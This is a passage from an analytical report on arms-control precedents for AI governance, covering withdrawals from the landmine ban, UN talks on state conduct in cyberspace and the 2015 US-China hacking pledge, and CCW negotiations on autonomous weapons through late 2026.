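Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under the convention, a country that is at war when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine announced in June 2025 that it would withdraw, but in July it told the UN it was suspending the treaty instead. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other members rejected the suspension that December and affirmed that the obligations apply during armed conflict. Several members, including Norway and Switzerland, had lodged formal objections. The campaign's 2026 report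 found that Ukraine had been using mines, and the decision did not stop it from doing so.

The wartime rule is meant to preserve restraint when it matters most, but it also gives a threatened country a reason to leave early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values having mines in a war at 10 and the harm to its reputation from leaving the treaty at 1. If it could leave on the day it was attacked, it would wait until then. Because it can't, it does better to leave as soon as it puts the chance of war above one in ten. Armies also need time to buy mines and train with them, so some of the five might have left early under any rule.

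Neither treaty has collapsed. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026, and Norwegian People's Aid cites Lebanon, which joined during a conflict on its own territory, as evidence that governments can accept the ban even when war is close. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 member countries in the cluster munitions treaty, probably including about a dozen that have signed but not ratified. The members met in Laos in September 2026 and condemned any use of the weapons, a Cambodian official told Agence Kampuchea Presse. But cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, most of them in Ukraine, which MAG says was a rise of almost 240 per cent from the year before.

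### When this route could suit AI

By leaving the CCW, the mine-ban states got a clear rule quickly but gave up any means of binding the largest armies. That trade can be worthwhile when each country that stops using a weapon reduces the harm, whatever other countries do. Suppose future members of a ban would cause 40 of every 100 injuries from a weapon, and outsiders would cause the other 60. A weak rule that everyone accepts might cut all use by a tenth and prevent 10 injuries. A total ban that members obey prevents 40 even if outsiders ignore it, and 52 if shame leads outsiders to cut their own use by a fifth. The weak rule is better only if it cuts total use by more than the ban would, which is unlikely when the heaviest users can veto it.

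Some restrictions on AI would also benefit the countries that adopt them whatever other governments do. If a group of countries forbade their police to identify people in crowds by face recognition, for example, their own citizens would benefit. The same may be true of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) urges governments to negotiate one in whatever forum will let them begin. But a government that fears its enemy will use such weapons would face the same choice as Finland and Poland, and would have to make it sooner if the weapons proved decisive in battle.

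Stigma also depends on visible evidence. Photographs of injured children helped make the case against landmines, and an investigator who digs up a mine can often identify its model and country of origin. After a drone strike, the wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. A ban on something visible, such as a government's announced policy or a product on sale, would be easier to enforce through public pressure than a ban that depended on what software did during an attack.

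Limits on developing frontier AI are a much worse fit. Destroying one country's landmines protects people even if its neighbour keeps its own, but a dangerous AI system built by a single developer could harm everyone. As Guerreschi argues, a treaty without the United States and China would fail however many other countries signed. It might even increase the risk slightly if members' more cautious researchers moved to companies in countries that had not signed.

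Smaller states have some leverage over AI that they lacked over landmines, which any army could make cheaply. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Taiwanese factories, so a coalition that included those suppliers could demand safety rules in return for access. But Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan all rely on military support from the United States, which is also a customer. If it pressed them to leave the coalition, they might well put their security ahead of the agreement, as five of the landmine ban's members did.

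## UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace, 1998 to 2026

Governments worried about state hacking have kept talking inside the United Nations since 1998, whereas campaigners against landmines left a blocked forum and wrote their treaty elsewhere. The governments have agreed on eleven voluntary norms and, since 2026, have had a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. They have no treaty limiting what states may do to one another's computers, and several governments that endorsed the norms have been accused of breaking them.

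### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia raised the subject of state conduct in cyberspace at the UN in 1998, and the General Assembly adopted its resolution without a vote. The Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, had warned that information weapons might do harm comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. Russia wanted a treaty, but the United States, which was ahead in the technology, thought existing law was enough and doubted that anyone could verify a ban on software.

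The two governments also disagreed about what the talks should cover. Russia and China use the term "information security", which for them includes hostile political content as well as damage to computers. Western governments feared that a treaty based on this definition would justify censorship.

The Assembly passed the work to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), which met in private and could issue a report only if all their members agreed. Four of the six groups issued one, according to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*. Later working groups were open to every UN member.

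| Years | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Expert group, 15 states | No report |
| 2009–2010 | Expert group, 15 states | A short report calling for more dialogue |
| 2012–2013 | Expert group, 15 states | International law applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–2015 | Expert group, 20 states | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | Expert group, 25 states | No report |
| 2019–2021 | Expert group, 25 states | Guidance on applying the norms |
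| 2019–2021 | Working group, all UN members | All members reaffirm the norms |
| 2021–2025 | Working group, all UN members | Plan for the Global Mechanism |

In 2013 the experts found that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computers. They did not settle how rules written for armies and borders apply to software.

In 2015 twenty governments, including China, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, agreed on eleven norms for state conduct in cyberspace, as the Carnegie Endowment recorded. Under three of them, states should not damage infrastructure that serves the public, attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. Under the other eight, they should take steps such as protecting their own infrastructure, reporting software flaws, helping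 countries under attack and considering all the evidence before blaming anyone.

The norm on infrastructure protects the most people, since an attack on a power grid or a water system can endanger thousands of civilians. *Disconnects in state cyber behaviour*, by the Swiss campaign group ICT4Peace, treats it as the most important of the eleven norms. But the norm covers only activity by a state "contrary to its obligations under international law", and governments disagree about which operations breach those obligations. It also covers only damage or disruption, so a government that hides malicious software in a rival's power grid for later use can argue that it has not yet caused either.

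### The breakdown of 2017 and the two rival groups

The fifth expert group tried to work out how international law applies in cyberspace, but could not agree on self-defence, countermeasures and international humanitarian law. Self-defence allows a state to use force against an armed attack. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts, such as disabling another country's servers, that a victim state may take to make a wrongdoer stop. International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how armies fight and protects civilians during a conflict. The United States wanted the report to confirm that all three apply to cyber operations. Cuba publicly refused, and Russia and China also had objections.

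Michele Markoff, the American negotiator, concluded that governments unwilling to confirm these rules must believe they can act in cyberspace without limits. Cuba's delegate argued that the text would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and legitimise punishment by states that merely claimed to be victims. Both arguments had merit. A right to respond can deter attackers, but it most benefits countries that can identify an attacker and retaliate. Cuba would have gained little from it and might have been a target of retaliation. Because the group worked by consensus, this dispute also blocked the parts of the report that members agreed on.

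In 2018 Russia proposed an Open-Ended Working Group, which any UN member could join, while the United States proposed another expert group. The General Assembly approved both that December, Russia's by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 must have voted for both.

Russia gained a forum where Western governments were a small minority and it could press for binding rules. It could also present itself as the country that had opened the talks to everyone. The United States kept a small group where legal experts could continue the work that had failed in 2017, and the US resolution invited the group's members to publish their national views on international law. Developing countries gained a seat, though a delegation with one diplomat on the subject now had to follow two sets of meetings.

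Both groups reached consensus in the spring of 2021, the working group in March and the expert group in May, although many observers had expected them to produce rival rulebooks. One reason is that the working group asked for little that was new. Its members reaffirmed the 2015 norms and moved the most disputed proposals into a summary issued by the chairman alone. The two sponsors also sat in both groups, so each could have retaliated if the other had blocked agreement in its group. Russia had a further interest in success because it had already persuaded the Assembly to create a second working group, for 2021 to 2025.

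The experts solved part of the 2017 problem with careful wording. They noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict, which answered Cuba's main complaint. Cuba's absence from the group also helped, and the same wording might have failed if the group had included one more determined opponent.

### Two conventions on cybercrime

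A similar contest over forums took place in criminal law. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened the Budapest Convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001. Its parties agree to outlaw offences such as hacking and online fraud and to help one another collect electronic evidence. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States and Japan, but Russia has not. It objected mainly to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if someone with the legal authority to disclose the data consents.

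Russia sought a UN treaty on cybercrime, and in 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin work on one. Western governments opposed this but took part once it had passed, and they won safeguards they would not have won by staying away. The negotiating committee could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. In August 2024 Iran called votes to remove several human rights provisions and lost them heavily. The committee then approved the text without a vote, and the Assembly adopted it that December. More than 60 countries signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

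Human rights groups and technology companies opposed the treaty. It lets governments request electronic evidence on any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. In some countries, such offences include criticising the government.

The voting rule probably contributed to this success, since Iran's objections would have blocked the convention under consensus. The subject was also easier to agree on, because the cybercrime convention obliges governments to pursue private criminals, whereas the norms limit what governments' own spies and soldiers may do.

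### The Global Mechanism

By the early 2020s most governments wanted a permanent forum but disagreed about its purpose. France, Egypt and other countries proposed one that would help states carry out the existing norms, while Russia wanted one that could draft binding law. On 11 July 2025 the second working group agreed by consensus to create a single permanent body for all UN members, the Global Mechanism, which avoided another split.

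The working group's final report added no new norms. It also left out any explicit mention of humanitarian law or human rights law, according to *A New Era in Cyber Diplomacy* by EU Cyber Direct, an EU-backed research project. The legal dispute of 2017 therefore remains unresolved. More governments have published positions on international law in cyberspace, and EU Cyber Direct counts over 100 that have done so individually or through bodies such as the African Union. Only 37 have published their own, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*.

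The most practical result of the UN talks is a directory that opened in May 2024. It lists diplomats and technical staff whom other governments can contact during an incident.

The Global Mechanism runs in five-year cycles, with a review conference in the fifth year. Each year the members hold a week of formal plenary meetings and a week of informal talks in two thematic groups, one on security threats and the other on helping countries build their defences. These two weeks are about half the meeting time of the old working group. The members make all decisions by consensus.

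At the organisational session in March 2026, the members elected Egriselda López of El Salvador to chair the talks but could not agree on an agenda for July. Iran and Russia argued that her draft agenda did not match the agreed mandate. The members also disagreed about who should appoint the co-facilitators, the diplomats who lead the thematic groups. López wanted to choose two for each group herself, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The European Union, the United States and Australia supported her. According to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026), Belarus, China, Iran and Russia wanted the members to choose by consensus, and Iran pointed out that negotiators had removed the chair's power of appointment from an earlier draft because they could not agree on it.

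These quarrels mattered because whoever leads an informal group has a large say in what it discusses and which experts speak. Russia and its supporters could veto a plenary decision, and they wanted the same control over the groups.

The first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July 2026, opened more smoothly. The members adopted an agenda for both 2026 and 2027 without objection. After consultations, López had named Australia and Egypt to facilitate the group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to facilitate the other. Nicaragua and Venezuela still argued that the members should have elected the facilitators or approved them by consensus, according to *GM summaries* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, but no government stopped the session over it.

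Delegates spent much of the first morning on a different veto, which lets any government bar a company, university or campaign group from the plenary without giving a reason. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 applicants, and Russia alone objected to 43, according to speakers in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the meeting. The blocked applicants included the EU's own security research institute and a cyber law centre at a Polish university. Russia's delegate said the blocked groups had engaged in "unfounded political attribution of computer attacks" or in propaganda. The EU had also blocked a Russian security company, but it published its reasons, which concerned the company's ties to Russia's security service.

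Kiribati's delegate explained that such exclusions harm small countries, which have few experts of their own and often rely on the excluded organisations to help defend their networks.

The thematic groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, with threats to critical infrastructure as a main subject. Canada and others argued that the objection rule did not apply to informal meetings, so organisations blocked under it could take part. China and Iran disagreed. China's delegate also said that letting the chair pick the topics with the most support would turn consensus into a kind of voting.

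The main disagreement has barely changed since 1998. Russia's delegation pushed for legally binding agreements in July, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that took part in the informal consultations. The EU wants governments to carry out the norms they already have, according to *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026) by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

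### Attacks on infrastructure since 2015

In December 2015, five months after the experts finished the norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for several hours. Ukraine and Western governments blamed Russia, which had helped to write the norms. Asia Times cited the attack as a sign that work on such controls was slow and incomplete. The attacks did not stop there:

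- In December 2016 malicious software cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.
- In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software around the world and disrupted ports, hospitals and factories. Estimates of the damage reached $10 billion.
- In 2022 attackers used new malware against the electricity supply in eastern Ukraine, but defenders stopped them in time.
- In 2025 hackers tampered with a dam in Norway that mainly serves a fish farm. Norway attributed the attack to Russian hackers, as Wydra recounts in a legal commentary.

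Russia denies responsibility for such attacks, and other countries are also under suspicion. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered American energy, water and transport networks, in some cases at least five years earlier, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. China denied it. In 2019 the press reported that American officials had planted code in Russia's power grid. Meyer judges that placing malware in rivals' civilian infrastructure is widespread and that states have often broken the norms.

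This list shows that the norms did not stop governments with a strong motive, but not whether the norms had any effect. Investigators learn only of attacks that someone detects and attributes, and nobody can count the attacks that officials considered and rejected. A rise in known attacks is also hard to interpret, because far more infrastructure is online than in 2015 and more companies are looking for intruders.

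A supporter of the norms could point out that most known destructive attacks on power supplies took place in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and that no government has publicly confirmed that another great power has switched off its grid in peacetime. The norms may have helped, but fear of retaliation would produce the same restraint, and it would also explain why governments prepare for attacks they do not carry out.

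### The attribution problem

A state that breaks a norm on hacking can often deny it, which makes penalties hard to apply. Investigators have to trace an attack through computers that the hackers may have hijacked in several other countries. They also compare the code, working hours and targets with those of earlier attacks, but hackers can copy one another's tools. Before the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, for example, Russian hackers disrupted the organisers' network with software designed to look North Korean.

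Investigators who identify the hackers still have to connect them to a government. Under the law of state responsibility, a government is responsible for its own agencies and for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not automatically responsible for patriotic volunteers or criminals on its territory. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017), which applies these rules to an intrusion into South Korea's military networks, questions whether anyone could attribute such an act to a state with absolute certainty. It also notes that espionage may not be an internationally wrongful act, depending on its severity and effects. A victim could therefore have no legal claim even after proving who broke in.

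Intelligence agencies are often more confident about who carried out an attack than the public evidence justifies, because their best proof may come from a spy or from their own access to the attacker's network, and they would lose that source if they published it. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gains 5 from punishing the right country and loses 20 from punishing the wrong one. If *p* is the probability that the suspect is guilty, punishment makes sense only if 5*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 0.8. A victim that estimates *p* at 0.9 from secret evidence will want to act, but an ally that sees only the published evidence and estimates *p* at 0.6 will not.

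Governments sometimes accuse a state jointly, as in February 2018, when the United States, the United Kingdom and several allies publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya. But these accusations come mostly from countries that share intelligence, so they persuade few other governments. No international body investigates attacks, and Russia's reason for excluding organisations in July 2026 suggests that creating one by consensus would be hard.

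By contrast, when the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, the two sides disagreed about how far the missile could fly but agreed that it was Russian.

### The 2015 pledge between the United States and China

One agreement on hacking allows a somewhat better test, because a company counted intrusions before and after it. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. Spying for national security remained allowed. The pledge was politically but not legally binding, and it followed US pressure. According to *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison 2019), a memo from Congress's research service, the United States had indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, and newspapers were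 reporting that sanctions might come even before Xi's visit. China sent a high-level delegation to Washington for four days of talks before the pledge was announced.

In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye studied the results. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in China's interests, using investigations of break-ins, networks it monitored for clients and data from its security products. It found 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them in the United States, as SecurityWeek reported. The count fell from 60 in February 2013 to a handful in 2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

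The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge could not have started it. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the public exposure of Chinese hacking units and the American indictments. In the nine months after the pledge, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan. Lawfare gave the agreement more credit, describing a steady decline before it and a rapid drop afterwards. The two accounts are compatible if the pledge reinforced a change already under way.

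CFR's *US China cyber espionage deal one year later* raises the possibility that the hackers may also have become harder to detect. Stealth alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 intrusions took place in a month in 2013 and FireEye saw 60 of them. If it later saw 6 of an unchanged 100, its detection rate must have dropped from 60 per cent to 6. If the rate had only halved, to 30 per cent, the true number would still have fallen to 20. But the figure of 60 came from one early month and from FireEye's own customers, and one critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor called the sample small.

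A more basic weakness is that the pledge concerned the purpose of intrusions, which FireEye's count did not measure. NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* reports that at least two American companies suffered intrusions in 2016, but both had government contracts, and FireEye saw no evidence that the hackers had taken data. A hacker who enters a defence supplier's network may be looking for military secrets, which the pledge allowed. Some activity also seems to have moved elsewhere. CFR cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

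According to the US government, the improvement did not last. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still conducting and supporting theft from American companies' networks. That November, in an update to a trade investigation, USTR (2018) reported that China had not fundamentally changed its conduct. The office also accused China of increasingly intense and sophisticated hacking, according to IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft*. China rejected the charge. The investigation served to justify tariffs, so the office had a reason to find violations, but relations had also soured by then and China had less to gain from keeping the pledge.

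Within a month of the pledge, China made a similar agreement with the United Kingdom, and the G20 group of large economies adopted the same norm that November. Neither commitment came with the threat of sanctions that had preceded the original pledge. The evidence therefore suggests that pressure was the main cause of the decline, and that the pledge gave Beijing a dignified way to respond to it.

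### A slow success or an outlived process?

Supporters of the UN talks expect norms to work slowly. The Strategist's *Controlling cyber conflict* (2017) notes that states took about two decades to reach their first cooperative agreements on nuclear weapons. On this view, governments first need a common vocabulary, and all 193 UN members now accept the same eleven norms. An American official defended the norms on similar grounds in 2024, according to The Record's *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official*. A government that suffers an attack can at least cite a standard the attacker has endorsed. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts it as an achievement in itself that governments created a permanent body by consensus while many other negotiations were breaking up.

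The nuclear comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because the cyber talks have produced neither a binding limit nor a way to check one in the 28 years since Russia's first resolution. Eighteen years after Hiroshima, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a binding treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and each could detect violations from a distance.

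Sceptics think the norms diplomats write do not match how states behave. ORF America's *In Cybserspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms* argues that the real norms are what governments do, which is to hack one another routinely, and compares the UN texts to road signs put up to direct a river. The talks have also lost some of their original purposes. Russia has not obtained the treaty it wanted, and the United States has not obtained confirmation that a victim may use countermeasures. Participants now spend much of their time discussing who may attend and preside.

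Making the talks permanent could make this worse. EU Cyber Direct observes that earlier groups agreed on texts largely because their mandates were about to expire, and the Global Mechanism has no deadline. Its review conference will decide how it works but not whether it continues. Meyer proposes a regular review as a better source of pressure. Governments would examine one another's compliance, as they already do for human rights at the UN, but any member could veto the proposal.

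The sceptics have the better evidence on state conduct, but the talks are not harmful, because governments have not relied on them. The United States continued to indict hackers, and the EU has adopted its largest package of cyber sanctions yet, over Russian activity. The directory of contacts costs little and might one day prevent a misunderstanding. The talks would do real damage only if governments accepted them as a substitute for defending their networks or penalising attackers.

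### Norms on hacking and norms on AI

Several governments and researchers see these talks as a model for AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines how the cyber norms might apply to military AI. The chair of the Global Mechanism also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance.

AI is likely to make attribution harder. At the July session, France, Japan and Brazil were among those who said AI speeds up the search for software flaws and lets less skilled groups mount serious attacks, UNIDIR reports. Investigators have often reasoned that only a few states could have built a particular weapon. If AI allows fifty groups to build it, investigators can no longer use its sophistication to narrow the list of suspects. A norm against using AI to attack hospitals would therefore be at least as easy to break and deny as the 2015 norm. Violations of a limit on training very large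 models would be easier to attribute, because a large data centre has a fixed location and an identifiable owner.

The 2015 pledge is a closer precedent for dealing with the theft of AI models. A government that stole a rival company's model to help its own companies would already violate it. But the same model may be useful for intelligence work or weapons design, so the government could call the theft national security spying, which the pledge never prohibited. A new agreement would have to ban the theft of certain models whatever the motive, and each government would have to give up a kind of espionage it may want to keep.

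## Autonomous weapons talks at the CCW, 2013 to 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons are the longest-running international negotiation about a use of AI. The CCW's parties took up the subject in November 2013. Thirteen years later, they have agreed on a description of these weapons but not on whether any rules for them should be binding. Meanwhile, armies have begun to use weapons that meet or nearly meet the description.

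The CCW seemed a promising forum. The main military powers all belong to it, and each of its protocols covers a particular kind of weapon, so the parties can add a new protocol without reopening the others.

### From informal meetings to eleven principles

Diplomats and specialists met informally in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all of them. The group had to cancel its first session, planned for August 2017, because several governments had not paid their dues. It met for the first time that November.

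In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them and cannot transfer that accountability to a machine. The principles are not binding and add little to existing law. Governments could endorse them either as a first step toward a treaty or as sufficient without one.

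That difference became public at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Many governments wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct a few weeks earlier, and Russia saw no need for new rules at all. The conference agreed only to continue the discussions, and the group met for another ten days the following year, according to the UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

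The group made somewhat more progress in 2023. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the group concluded that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of attacks with these weapons, and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. That November the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed supporters to start preparing a treaty and opponents to take part without conceding that there would be one.

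This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the group's chairman, Robert in den Bosch. He wrote a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They submitted the same statement to the parties' annual meeting that November. The meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

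### Ban some systems and restrict the rest

Most governments that want new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The restrictions might limit an attack's duration, area and kinds of target. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Spain's delegate said that every delegation had come to accept this structure, while Cuba's complained that the final text did not reflect it.

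Governments can support the two-tier approach while disagreeing about which weapons to ban. A narrow version bans only weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, such as those whose effects nobody can confine to military targets. Those weapons are already illegal, so the ban would clarify the law without extending it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning every autonomous weapon that targets people. Armies could use the remaining systems only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because other objects can gain or lose their status as lawful targets. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, for example, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it.

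Suppose an army builds a drone that patrols a trench line and attacks anyone carrying a rifle. Under the narrow ban, the army's lawyers would have to decide whether the drone can recognise a surrendering soldier, and they might conclude that it can. Under the ICRC's version, the drone would be illegal however well it performed. The narrow ban therefore leaves each government to judge its own weapons, which is a large part of its appeal to governments developing them.

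A draft discussed in January 2026 included an exception that would have let states develop and acquire prohibited systems for training and countermeasures. The chairman had taken the exception from the cluster munitions treaty, but participants pointed out that he had omitted the reporting duties that the treaty attaches to it, according to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

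### What counts as an autonomous weapon

For decades, navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and few governments want to ban them. A definition of autonomous weapons therefore has to include the ones that worry people without including much ordinary equipment.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend as much on how people use it as on its design. The United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. American rules class the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular tank and fires, but it can count as autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find a tank on its own.

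Negotiators also argued over single verbs. Some definitions cover weapons able to "select and engage" targets without human intervention, while the chairman's required a weapon to "identify, select, and engage" them (Sari 2026). Acheson reports that several observers thought the extra verb narrowed the definition. If a weapon has to perform all three tasks, a manufacturer might avoid the rules by leaving one to a person. For instance, an operator could confirm that the shapes on a screen are vehicles while software decides which to destroy. To limit this risk, the December 2025 draft, the UN's *Rolling Text* (2025), added that a system could still be autonomous if a person had set the parameters for its targets.

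The definition agreed in September 2026 depends on what a system "is capable of". On the last afternoon, in den Bosch read out his understanding of it, according to a UN transcript. He said that a system's purpose or main function does not matter, and that the group had declined to adopt proposals based on either. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. On this reading, a weapon ordered to destroy any tank in a valley stays within the definition because the weapon selects which tanks to attack, while an order to destroy one particular column of tanks may take it outside.

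If only capability counts, it is hard to see why the commander's choice of targets in one attack should change the weapon's status. Governments have already begun to read the definition differently. Ireland and Colombia treat the chairman's statement as part of what they agreed, while Türkiye put on record that the definition is merely descriptive and does not prejudice later understandings. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a legal analysis, questions in its subtitle whether the consensus reflects agreement.

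### How much control a person needs

Nearly every government accepts that people should have some control over autonomous weapons. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". Since 2012 the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment". The chairman's drafts combined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the final text refers to "control and human judgment".

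These phrases can lead to different rules. A commander who studies a map, confirms that an area is free of civilians and sends a weapon to search it for an hour has exercised judgment. But if a family drives into the area after forty minutes, only someone who can watch the weapon and stop it still has control. An army could therefore use weapons that lose contact with their operators under a rule that requires only judgment, but not under one that requires continuous control.

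The September text leaves most of this open. Italy's delegate noted that it lets people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye said it did not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. The ICRC had praised the July draft for specific measures that showed armies what human control would involve in practice. After the final session, its delegate said the report instead restated general principles of law, and called this "a missed opportunity".

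### The text of September 2026

On the morning of 3 September, with a day and a half left, the group's chairman, in den Bosch, presented a revised draft and explained his changes, as the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. One change shows how consensus shaped the text. He deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters that used the word "shall". Some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might make existing legal duties look optional.

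On Friday evening the chairman proposed that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline. The meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, but the report is dated the 4th. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other governments had insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. Further deletions left the final text with no mention of ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons. It referred only to international humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions had covered all international law, which would include human rights law.

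The text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC considered these central because an army cannot confine an attack to lawful targets if it does not know how its weapon will behave. The objectors had a legal point, since humanitarian law has no settled definition of these terms, as In den Bosch acknowledged when he tried to save the paragraph by explaining what each term meant in context.

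Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Under a consensus rule, a government gains leverage by waiting until the end, because the others have by then worked on the text for three years and have only hours left to save it.

The remaining text still matters because all 128 parties accepted a definition, the need for human judgment and control, measures to reduce bias in targeting, and the principle that accountability stays with people. The American delegate said that agreement on a definition had "long eluded us" and praised the result as flexible and clear. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought that the group might well fail to reach consensus and that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The group did reach consensus, in part by removing what it could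 not agree on, but the forecast about treaty negotiations proved correct.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the membership for the first time.

At the preparatory meeting in September, Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand said they would not accept a simple extension of the existing mandate. Panama doubted that the group was worth its cost without a mandate to negotiate and suggested cutting its meetings to five days. The ICRC's delegate repeatedly described the group's mandate as finished. The United States wanted several more years of work, with more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges on how armies apply the law. Russia wanted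 the group to remain "a forum for discussions".

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Midway through, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so some may be less firm supporters than the title suggests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding text. Russia raised procedural objections about observers, the states and organisations that attend without being parties.

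The delegates settled on a compromise on Saturday 21 November, a day late.

| | Task | Legal form | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate of 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument | Left open | Three years |
| Treaty supporters' aim in 2026 | Negotiate a protocol | Binding | As soon as possible |
| American proposal in 2026 | Work towards a text | Non-binding | Five years |
| Decision of November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument | Left open | Two years, 2027 and 2028 |

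The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, which only allowed the group to list what an instrument might contain. The group is now to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. It has less than half the time the United States proposed. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome, saying the consensus rule prevented an immediate treaty mandate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

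Both descriptions are accurate, but the compromise has a serious weakness. The parties will decide on the legal form only after the drafting is complete, when any one of them can object. Governments that want a binding protocol may make concessions for two years and still end up with a voluntary framework.

### Why 163 votes were not enough

Treaty supporters have done much better in the UN General Assembly, which first adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In the First Committee, 164 states voted for that resolution, and later ones received 161 votes in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. The resolutions asked for fairly little. The 2023 text requested a report on governments' views, and the 2024 text arranged consultations in New York, where the roughly one-third of UN members outside the CCW could take part. The United States voted for both but against the 2025 resolution.

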